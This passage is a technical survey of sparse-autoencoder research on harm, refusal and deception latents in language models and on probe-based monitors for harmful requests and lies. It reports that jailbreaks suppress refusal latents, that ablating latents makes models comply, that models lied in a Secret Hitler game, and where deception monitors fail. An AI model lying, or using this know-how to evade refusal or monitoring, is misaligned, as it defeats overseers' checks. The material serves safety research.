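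| "What did I have for breakfast?" The model says it can't know. | No | No | Yes | No |

Another way to separate them is to keep the dangerous text and change the task. Smith and colleagues asked the model to count the words in a harmful request, repeat it in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. The topic and most of the wording stay the same, but the user is no longer asking for help with anything harmful.

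### Searching by comparing prompts

The search starts with pairs of prompts that have the same form but differ in whether the request is harmful. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for the steps to build a bomb and the steps to build a cake. A latent that activates differently on these two requests is unlikely to be tracking grammar or length.

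Taking harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets is riskier, because the datasets may also differ in format. When Smith and colleagues compared harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, one of the latents that best separated them seemed to represent question marks. The HarmBench prompts were all instructions, while Alpaca included questions. Testing on more prompts from the same two datasets wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because those prompts would have differed in the same way.

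The researcher then records the latents at several layers and chooses which tokens to examine. A latent for weapons may activate on the word "bomb" but be inactive by the end of the prompt. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal latents were most active on the special tokens at the end of the prompt, and that leaving those tokens out made the latents much less active. Looking only at the last token is therefore reasonable for refusal but can miss latents for topics. Taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt finds both kinds, but it also includes more latents that respond to single words.

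A simple way to rank the latents is by how often they fire:

separation score = share of harmful prompts on which the latent fires − share of harmless prompts on which it fires

A latent that fires on 46 of 50 harmful prompts and 3 of 50 harmless ones scores 0.92 − 0.06 = 0.86. This score doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires, so it misses a latent that fires on every prompt but more strongly on the harmful ones. A t-statistic can detect such a latent because it divides the difference between the two average strengths by the uncertainty in that difference.

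Both measures can favour latents that have no influence on the model's reply. Ranking by effect avoids this. The direct method is to set one latent to its value on the harmless prompt, rerun the model on the harmful prompt, and see how the output changes. Doing this for every latent would take thousands of runs, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching:

effect of latent i ≈ (strength on harmless prompt − strength on harmful prompt) × ∂m/∂aᵢ

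Here aᵢ is the latent's strength, and m measures the output, for example the probability that the reply begins with "Here" minus the probability that it begins with "I", as in "I am sorry". If a latent has strength 4 on the bomb prompt and 0 on the cake prompt, and the gradient is −0.1, the estimated effect is (0 − 4) × (−0.1) = 0.4. Setting the latent to zero should therefore move the model towards complying. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all the latents at once.

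This method is limited because it considers only the first word of the reply. When Yeo and colleagues used it alone on Gemma 2 2B, the top latents often concerned creativity or programming syntax. They got better results by first computing a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. At each layer, they kept the ten latents whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, then used attribution patching to choose 20 of these across all layers.

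They also compared the methods by changing the latents selected with each one and testing the model on school mathematics problems. In Gemma, changing the latents with the largest difference in strength cut accuracy from 62% to 23%, which means that many of those latents must have affected more than refusal. Changing the 20 latents selected with the combined method only lowered accuracy to 60%. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy hardly changed with any of the methods.

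However the latents are ranked, the researcher still has to read the text that activates the top ones, including text that activates them only weakly. Finally, the researcher tests the latents on new prompts from other sources, and raises or removes each one to check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

### A worked example with known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) followed nearly all of these steps to study whether a model recognises a name, which affects whether it answers a question, makes something up or says it doesn't know. They used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and repeated the work with Llama Scope.

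The researchers collected 34,734 names from the public database Wikidata: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. They asked each model for facts about every name, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. This is better than judging by fame because the labels reflect what each model can recall, although a lucky guess can still put a name in the wrong group.

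The team split the names into training (50%), validation (10%) and test (40%) sets. It measured how often every latent at every layer fired on the last token of each name, and computed separation scores for known and unknown names. It did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by its lowest score of the four. A latent that scored 0.9 on players and 0.1 on songs would therefore rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four. The team also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

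In all three models, the best latents were in the middle layers. One latent in Gemma 2 2B fired on names the model could recall facts about, such as LeBron James, and another fired on names it couldn't, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. The team then tested the best latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of new songs on which the latent fires | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
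|---|---|---|---|
| Known-name latent | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-name latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the right direction, but the unknown-name latents in the Gemma models missed nearly half of the new songs. The team acknowledges that some titles may still have appeared in the training data.

Ferrando and colleagues also checked whether the latents just tracked how predictable a token was, since famous names are easier to predict. They found almost no relationship between the latents' activity and token probabilities on ordinary web text. The largest correlation for any of the six latents was 0.067.

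They asked the chat models 100 questions about unknown names while adding the unknown-name latent's direction to the activations. Gemma 2 2B refused nearly every question. Removing that direction from everything the model wrote to the residual stream made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama, where raising the known-name latent did not reduce refusals at all.

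One successful example isn't enough, as comparisons with random latents show. Ferrando and colleagues raised the unknown-name latent and measured how strongly later attention heads drew on the name, then repeated this with ten random latents from the same layer at the same strength. The unknown-name latent reduced attention to the name significantly more than nine of the ten random latents in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but in Gemma 2 9B it did so for only one of the ten. The second-ranked latent in the 9B model had a larger effect than nine of the ten, so it's worth testing several candidates before deciding that a search has failed.

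### How automated interpretation makes and scores labels

Searching labels is much quicker than building a dataset, but it depends on how good the labels are. A language model writes each label by describing what activates the latent, based on example text. In the version Smith and colleagues used, the model is given the passages that activate the latent most strongly, some from each level of activation strength, and some random passages that don't activate it.

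To score the description, a language model uses it to make predictions about passages it hasn't seen. Several kinds of prediction are in use:

- In simulation, the model estimates the latent's strength, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the true values.
- In detection, it decides which passages activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the latent fires on those words.
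- In intervention scoring, the test is whether someone can interpret what happens when a researcher changes the latent.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates fuzzing with a latent for the tight end position in American football. The model should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" marked. Fuzzing catches an error that detection can miss. For example, a latent that fires on full stops in crime reports could pass a detection test with the label "violent crime", because the label matches the right passages, but fuzzing would show that it matches the wrong words. EleutherAI's summary of the paper adds that intervention scoring can explain latents that the other methods miss.

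These scores do little to distinguish the four meanings of "harm". If the test passages that don't activate the latent are recipes and football reports, the labels "violence" and "requests for help with violence" will both predict the latent's activations well. A researcher can make the test harder by adding news reports about violence. Scores also depend heavily on the procedure, so it is unsafe to compare scores from different sources. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the pipeline.

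### How many latents make sense

He et al. checked 768 latents from layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama 3.1 8B, half from Llama Scope's 32k SAEs and half from comparison SAEs with plain ReLU. GPT-4o read the 20 strongest examples for each latent, described the pattern and rated it from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). The researchers read a subset themselves and found that about 10% were uninterpretable. They did not sort the rest because levels 2 to 5 were hard to tell apart, so the other 90% includes latents with only a loose theme. The ratings also covered only the strongest activations, and the pattern may break down at weaker ones.

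Averages like this can be misleading because they give every latent equal weight. Suppose an SAE has 990 clear latents that each fire on one token in a thousand, and 10 obscure ones that each fire on half of all tokens. If the clear ones score 0.9 and the obscure ones 0.1, the plain average is 0.89. But on a typical token about one clear latent and five obscure ones are active. Weighting each score by how often the latent fires gives 0.23, which is closer to what a researcher will see when looking at the active latents. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

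The weighted average is a good measure of an SAE as a whole, but it provides almost no information about rare latents. A latent for nerve agents that fires once in ten million tokens hardly affects the average, however misleading its label is. Researchers should check such a latent's individual score and examples before relying on it.

### When labels point the wrong way

Searching by label can also miss important latents. One of the Llama latents that Yeo and colleagues found to influence refusal, number 26994 at layer 10, has a label about advertising and promotional content, so a search for "refusal" would not have found it.

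Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They collected 2,538 latents in Gemma 2 2B and 110 in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal helped make the model comply with harmful prompts, then looked up their labels on Neuronpedia. Some labels mentioned harm or violence, but most were about programming constructs and punctuation. The labels may be poor because they come from ordinary text instead of chat, or the latents may represent grammar that the model needs for any reply. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) avoids the problem by reading the labels only after choosing the latents.

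Label searches work best for topics, because a topic latent fires on words in the text given to the labelling model. A refusal latent may fire on chat tokens that ordinary text doesn't contain.

### Wars, pandemics and scams

Llama Scope has a good example of topic latents. The paper starts with a latent at layer 15 that fires on major historical events, particularly harmful ones, and collects the latents with the most similar directions in three SAEs. The resulting 36 latents have labels such as the Second World War, the Holocaust, COVID-19, climate change, hurricane names and crashes. Even the least similar pair has a cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with a maximum of about 0.1 among random directions.

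The researchers called this cluster "threats to humanity", which probably makes it sound more useful for safety than it is. A pupil's question about the Blitz should activate several of these latents, while a request for help with tax fraud might activate none. The cluster also includes Brexit and a latent for historical movements, so its common theme may be historical events as much as danger. Someone could use it to find text about disasters, but the study does not link it to a user's intentions.

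Google DeepMind's interpretability team made Neuronpedia's demo of safety-relevant latents in Gemma 3 27B for people who already know the basics, and directs beginners to the demo for the first Gemma Scope. "Safety-relevant" can cover all four meanings, so the same questions apply to each latent. For example, the online scam latent that Google DeepMind used in its announcement of the suite might activate on a news report about fraud, a request to write a fraudulent email, or a question from a worried victim. Testing a sentence of each kind takes a few minutes and reveals much more about the latent than its label does.

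### Separating harm from refusal

Yeo and colleagues looked for separate harm and refusal latents in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They listed influential latents for each of seven categories of harmful questions, including fraud and physical harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama were on every list. The team called these refusal latents and the others harm latents.

Changing the refusal latents made the models comply much more often than changing the harm latents did. The team then scaled the harm latents to negative values and measured the effect on the refusal latents. As a control, it did the same with 100 times as many randomly chosen latents.

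| Model | Latents changed | Fall in refusal latents | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

This suggests that the word "bomb" activates harm latents, which activate refusal latents at the end of the prompt, and the model then begins its reply with "I".

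The names of the two groups are less well supported than the effect. A latent that appears on all seven lists could represent harmful requests in general rather than the decision to refuse. To tell which, a researcher has to keep the request the same and change whether the model refuses it.

The team's jailbreak experiment comes close to this. Yeo and colleagues took disguised requests that had worked as jailbreaks, had GPT-4o rewrite them in plainly harmful language, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain version. In Llama, the refusal latents were 40% weaker on the disguised version and the harm latents only 10% weaker, as if the model still represented the harm but no longer refused. The difference was less clear in Gemma, where the refusal latents were 73% weaker and the harm latents 49% weaker. The disguise also changed the wording, which the team thinks may explain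 why Gemma's harm latents weakened. When the disguise had failed as a jailbreak, the refusal latents were only 18% weaker in Gemma and 10% weaker in Llama.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the latents it selected had weaker activations when a jailbreak was present, which suggests that jailbreaks often work by suppressing latents that the harmful request would otherwise activate.

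Refusals unrelated to harm make it easier to test whether a latent tracks harm or refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) studied 11 types of refusal, from hate speech and crime to questions that are too vague or that assume the model has a body. For each type, it ranked latents in Gemma Scope's chat SAEs by separation score, using only prompts that the model had correctly refused or correctly answered. Within a type such as crime, the model refused every harmful prompt in this comparison and answered every harmless one, so a high score could reflect either harm or refusal. But a latent that ranks highly for both crime and vague questions can't be tracking harm.

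Joad and colleagues found a substantial group of latents shared across types of refusal, and many others specific to particular types or styles. When they removed the direction for safety refusals from the activations, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Different types of refusal therefore seem to share part of their mechanism, but not all of it.

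### Surface wording

Some of that core may concern the wording of a refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used an SAE from Qwen-Scope to compare questions that Qwen3-1.7B declined with ones it answered wrongly. The refusal direction broke down into several latents for register, or style of language. Only one, number 2191, promoted the opening word "As", as in "As an AI", and the causal effect came through that word. Raising such a latent can produce refusals, but the latent may not activate when a model refuses in other words. The same search through all 32,768 latents found no equivalent for wrong answers, only latents for topics, phrasing and format.

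Choosing latents from very few examples makes this confusion more likely. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose candidate latents for Qwen3 that fired often and strongly during one refusal, an apology for not helping with hacking. A latent chosen this way could represent apologies, computers or refusal. The team used steering to show that some of its choices could make the model refuse, which ranking latents on a single example could not have shown.

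*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes the same problem for reasoning, where a latent that fires on a cue word can separate reasoning from other text without representing reasoning. A researcher can check a harm latent for this problem by adding the suspect word to harmless text. If the latent fires, it responds at least partly to the word. It may also respond to the harm, so the researcher should also try harmful requests without the word.

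### Safety latents across languages

Most searches use English prompts. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) searched with prompts in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. They used Gemma Scope for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained their own SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

They began with 7,745 questions about harmful or ethically doubtful uses of technology, translated them, and had language models judge each reply. They then scored every latent on the last token of the prompt:

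score = MI(s, y) × sign(average strength before harmful replies − average strength before harmless replies)

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing the latent's strength s reduces uncertainty about y, the judgement of the reply. The five latents with the highest scores became the harm latents for that layer and language, and those at the bottom of the ranking became the harmless latents.

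Upadhyaya and Sikdar use "harm" to describe the model's reply, which almost reverses the word's meaning in the work of Yeo and colleagues. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's harm latents are active before the model gives a harmful answer, while those of Yeo and colleagues help to cause a refusal. Combining the two lists would mix latents with opposite effects.

In Gemma and Qwen, both harm and harmless latents were most informative in the last third of the layers for every language. Llama had three exceptions, including the harm latents for English, which peaked at layer 19 of 32. But in Gemma and Llama, languages shared the most latents in the middle layers. In Gemma's middle layers, for example, the harmless latents for German and Chinese had an overlap of 0.43, about the same as two lists of five latents that share three. English shared the least with other languages. In Gemma's late layers, its overlap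 with any of them was at most 0.04, or less than half a shared latent on average. Harm latents found with English prompts may therefore be almost useless for Hindi.

Some of these latents also carry information about language. In Llama and Qwen, the harm latents for Hindi had directions similar to those of latents that identify Hindi, with average cosine similarities of 0.52 and 0.54. In Gemma, the average was 0.04. Removing the harm latents reduced harmful replies in all three models, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their replies in Hindi, while Gemma still replied in Hindi. In another test, the researchers removed Vietnamese harmless latents and replaced Vietnamese harm latents with Chinese ones. The share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen and by less than one point in Llama.

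The contrast between Gemma and the other models may come partly from the SAEs. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own SAEs on the chat models, but Gemma Scope covers only three layers of the 9B chat model, so most of the Gemma SAEs must have come from the base model. Either way, it helps to search each language separately and to use the same mix of languages for harmful and harmless prompts. If most of the harmful prompts are in Hindi, the top-ranked latent may represent Hindi rather than harm.

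### Common errors

Most mistakes in a search leave recognisable signs:

- If a latent separates the original prompts perfectly but fails on prompts from another source, the two groups probably differed in format. The latent's strongest examples will often share a punctuation mark or a sentence type.
- If it fires on history lessons or on a request to count the words in a threat, it tracks a topic or wording instead of a harmful request.
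- If many unrelated latents have perfect scores, there are probably too few prompts. With five on each side, a latent that fires at random on half of all prompts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of separating them perfectly. If only 1% of 131,072 latents behave that way, at least one should do so by luck.
- If the model clearly refuses but no refusal latent appears, the researcher may have recorded the wrong tokens or layers. The chat tokens at the end of the prompt are the first place to look.
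- If a latent misses the most ordinary cases of a concept, absorption may have moved them to more specific latents.
- If random latents of the same strength change the behaviour just as much, the effect comes from disturbing the model and not from the chosen latent.
- If a model seems to comply more and more as the intervention gets stronger, the replies may have stopped making sense. When Yeo and colleagues pushed Llama too hard, it sometimes wrote "the" over and over. A search for refusal phrases counted this as compliance, and the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged it as harmful. The HarmBench classifier, which also checks whether a reply carries out the request, correctly rejected it.

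## Detecting harmful requests and deception

Researchers who have found latents related to harm can use them in a monitor that flags harmful requests, or replies in which the model lies. A linear probe trained on labelled examples can already do this, so an SAE has to improve on the probe to be worth using. In most published comparisons SAEs haven't outperformed probes, although they have been useful for finding out what a classifier has learned.

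### How an SAE can serve as a classifier

A linear probe computes a score from the activation x:

score = w · x + b

It has one weight for each number in the activation, or 3,584 for the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. Training adjusts the weights until harmful examples score higher than harmless ones. An SAE can replace the raw activations in three ways:

- A single latent's strength can be the score. The researcher only has to choose the latent and a threshold.
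- A k-sparse probe uses k latents. The researcher usually picks those whose average strengths differ most between harmful and harmless training examples, then trains one weight for each.
- An ordinary linear probe can be trained on the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, instead of x. This isn't sparse, but it tests whether the SAE has kept the relevant information.

When a latent is active, its strength is a linear function of x. A k-sparse probe is therefore close to a linear probe that can use only k directions, fixed in advance by the SAE. An ordinary probe can use any direction, so it should usually fit its training data better.

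Researchers hoped that sparse probes would do better on unfamiliar data. A probe with thousands of weights can learn accidental properties of its training set, such as the harmful prompts being longer. If an SAE has latents for danger and violence, a probe limited to a few latents should rely on those and be less likely to learn accidental properties, so it should keep working when the style of the prompts changes.

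Classifying a whole prompt requires combining or choosing among its tokens, so the researcher also has to decide which tokens to use. A probe can use the latent activations at the last token alone, or it can use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). This choice explains some of the disagreement between studies.

### What AUROC measures

Most of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, only 0.6 against 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the classifier tends to score negative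 examples higher than positive ones.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable monitor, because a monitor has to work at one threshold, usually a strict one. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification by AI agents that use tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%. Even the 2% rate may be too high in practice, because an honest run of 50 turns would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if errors on different turns were independent.

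### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to test whether classifiers could recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar data. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to answer it, so a classifier that only predicted refusal would misclassify such requests.

The team trained on 4,046 examples, held back 1,014 similar ones for validation, and built an out-of-distribution set of 3,850 with different sources, jailbreaks and ways of making harmful text harmless.

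| | Training and validation | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", an adversarial suffix, two role-play prompts | "Evil confidant", a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Harmless tasks using harmful text | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |

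Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder.

A linear probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent did not fit even the training set well. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to classify the training and validation sets almost perfectly. But these k-sparse probes did distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, where the team had expected them to do better.

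The SAEs finetuned on real chat did better than the original chat SAEs but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Probes trained on the SAE reconstructions have a lower AUROC than a probe trained on the raw activations, which shows that the SAEs lost some of the information. The table gives the drop in AUROC.

| Source of the reconstruction | Training set | In-distribution test | Out of distribution |
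|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE finetuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data, a probe on the original SAE's reconstruction does almost as well as one on the raw activations. Out of distribution, it puts about 49 pairs in a thousand in the wrong order, compared with about one for the raw activations. Tests on familiar prompts alone would have missed this loss.

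### Why the sparse probes did worse

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn: noise, which is specific to the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original distribution but fail elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new examples from the original distribution, so noise can't explain the difference between them. The sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations or captured less of the true signal.

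One possible reason is that "harmful intent" is a complex concept. The team had assumed it combines a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity. If it combines many more, even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. The concept may also be fuzzy, since it partly reflects the values of whoever labelled the data. But if it is that fuzzy, the linear probe's success on prompts from other sources is surprising.

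Alternatively, the concept may be simple but the SAE may represent it poorly. Its latents may mix the relevant concepts with others, or it may lack some of the necessary directions. The reconstruction results support this explanation, because even a probe with access to every latent did worse out of distribution. The improvement from chat finetuning also suggests that the SAE was part of the problem.

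An SAE may also represent spurious cues just as well as real ones. A k-sparse probe can use only a few latents, but nothing favors a latent for violence over one for question marks. Researchers could remove the suspicious latents by hand, but Smith and colleagues had already done something equivalent by cleaning the dataset, which also helped the linear probe.

The team guesses that several of these explanations are partly right, but the experiment can't separate them. Better training might fix a missing latent, but a concept that needs hundreds of latents would be a problem for the whole approach.

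A reader commenting on the study offered another explanation, that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who made the datasets. A latent that matched the model's concept exactly would then match the human labels less well than a probe trained on them, though it might better predict what the model will do. The reader suggested testing whether latents can predict a refusal from part of a prompt. That test would be useful for safety work because a monitor often needs to anticipate the model's behaviour as well as judge the user's intentions.

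### A comparison across 113 datasets

One task could have been a bad match for SAEs, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with other methods on 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, addresses in Manhattan and sentences that logically follow from others. Most experiments used Gemma Scope at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers repeated the main ones with Llama Scope.

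Kantamneni et al. tested whether a practitioner who already had five standard methods would benefit from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. Choosing by validation score matters because someone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will sometimes beat the standard methods by luck. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they made this mistake at first on very noisy datasets, and that the apparent advantage of SAE probes disappeared when they chose methods by validation score.

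With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected this, since an SAE discards some information. They hoped for better results in conditions where an ordinary probe is hard to train:

- With scarce data, they used as few as two training examples.
- With unbalanced data, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
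- With mislabelled data, they flipped up to half of the labels.
- With shifted data, they tested on prompts that differed from the training prompts, for example by translating them.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in the first two conditions, though the procedure chose them for as many as 40 datasets. In the other two, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard kind of linear probe. The SAE probe again had no overall advantage and often did worse on shifted data.

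One of the failures on shifted data occurred because a latent represented a narrower concept than its label suggested, not because it relied on a spurious cue. Latent 122774 had a reasonable label, "mentions of living rooms", and detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase alone in 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English phrase and didn't fire on the French one at all.

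The researchers also asked a language model to rank latents by relevance so they could drop those that looked spurious. On two datasets, this raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it.

Choosing a different SAE didn't change the overall result. Width made little difference, while SAEs with a higher L0 and probes with more latents did better. Someone building a classifier should therefore try the highest L0 available, even though a medium L0 is easier to read. Among the eight types of SAE compared, including Matryoshka SAEs, newer types did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

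A reply to Kantamneni and Engels's post argues that even an ideal SAE might lose this comparison. All the main experiments used one layer, and a model may represent some concepts clearly only at other layers. It may have no direction at any layer for other concepts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. An ordinary probe can still combine hundreds of weakly related directions, while a k-sparse probe can't. This is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of how well SAEs decompose activations, but the ordinary probe is still the better choice for someone who needs a classifier.

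### Where SAE probes did better

Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes for recognising prompts related to biological weapons. With max-pooling, SAE probes roughly matched or slightly outperformed ordinary probes on synthetic prompts. Ordinary probes did slightly better on prompts written by people.

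The SAE probe outperformed the ordinary probe most on prompts that the team had translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, which represents data as strings of letters and digits. Its AUROC on these prompts was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary probe. The SAE probe could combine many latents, and 90% of the text used to train that SAE was about biology, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the "living room" result. The released suites are not specialised in this way, so a researcher who wants the same advantage may have to finetune an SAE on the subject first.

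OpenAI's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared probes on GPT-4o for harassment, violence, factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews. Given enough data, max-pooled SAE probes generally beat ordinary probes on the last token. For harassment, as few as ten latents were competitive when training data was plentiful. But in two of four tests on unfamiliar data, the SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary probes that had scored similarly on familiar data. Probes trained on English generalised particularly badly to other languages.

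Kantamneni and colleagues offer an explanation for Anthropic's advantage that also applies to OpenAI's. A max-pooled SAE probe can use evidence from the whole prompt, while a probe on the last token has only what the model has gathered there. Max-pooling raw activations isn't a fair alternative, because the individual numbers in an activation don't usually have separate meanings. The researchers instead built an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to consider:

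score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), with a = softmax(x_t · q)

Here x_t is the activation on token t. The vector q determines the weight a_t of each token, and v determines how harmful each token looks. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1.

On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary probes 2.2% of the time when both used only the last token. Max-pooling the SAE latents across tokens raised this win rate to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the researchers let ordinary probes weigh multiple tokens too. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from using more tokens. This fits DeepMind's experiment, in which max-pooling helped only a little. The team suspected that Gemma's activations on the token ending the user's turn already combined the evidence of harm.

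An ordinary probe also needs the least extra computation of any monitor, because the model computes the activations anyway. Tillman and Mossing got good results with little training data by asking GPT-4o whether a passage contained, for example, violence, and then probing the activations at the end of the question. This generalised better than the SAE probes, but it requires running the model again on every passage. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model finetuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. Anthropic has studied probes and partly finetuned models as replacements for separate safety classifiers. Its best method adds one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that adds about 25% to the computation needed to run the model.

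### Do "deception" latents fire when a model lies?

Lying is harder to detect than a harmful request because a lie and an honest mistake can have exactly the same wording. A latent that fired whenever the model generated a statement it represented as false would be very useful. Many SAEs have latents with labels such as "deception", but these may respond only to passages about deception, such as those in spy novels.

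DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether models would lie in a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. They gave each model an invented history of the game, made it the hidden leader, and had the other players demand to know its allegiance. Telling the truth would probably lose the game, and all 38 models lied at least once.

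The researchers then looked at Gemma Scope latents with relevant labels. Latents for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive during most of the lies, so someone relying on those labels would have missed them. Only latent 5665, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. The result is preliminary because the researchers ran only 2 to 30 trials per model and did not measure how often the latents fired in honest games.

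Choosing latents by their activity gave more encouraging results. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues had a Llama 3.3 70B model act as a stock trader and gave it 149 prompts that gave it an incentive to trade on inside information. They recorded the activity of latents from Goodfire's SAEs for the 8B and 70B models. Plots of these latents separated cases where the model made the trade from cases where it refused.

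However, making an illegal trade is different from lying about it. The four most distinctive latents that the researchers list for the 8B model concern quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These topics would be expected in any discussion of a trade, legal or illegal. The researchers also didn't test a classifier on new prompts, so the plots don't show that the latents could detect misconduct.

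### Training a lie detector

Researchers who have labelled examples of lies can train a classifier on them instead of relying on the labels given to SAE latents. Apollo Research did this on Llama 3.3 70B in early 2025, using scenarios such as role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). It tried both SAE probes and linear probes, and Smith and colleagues report that the linear probes did better.

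Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made a similar comparison on Gemma 2 27B. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression probe. The last column is for a probe trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using raw activations from a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive.

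| Kind of lie | Raw activations | Gemma Scope latents | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity when told to be convincing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Giving wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous subjects | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The SAE made little difference, and both kinds of probe were useless on most of the lies. The last row is the most worrying because the probes tended to give honest replies higher deception scores than lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a plain fabrication in nearly the opposite way to a false denial of dangerous knowledge. The last column shows that the activations contain evidence of these lies, but probes trained on other lies don't detect it.

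The paper gives the layer for its SAE results as 31, but Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 27B model cover only layers 10, 22 and 34. If the researchers ran an SAE from one layer on activations from another, the comparison may be unfair to SAEs. The study also used the original Gemma Scope, so its results provide little evidence about the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2.

Deception may be a poor target for a sparse probe. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to recognise deceptive arguments, removed the direction it used from the activations, and trained another on what remained. Repeating this, they found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Some of these may reflect style or subject matter. Still, if the evidence is spread over dozens of directions, a classifier that uses one latent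 will miss most of it.

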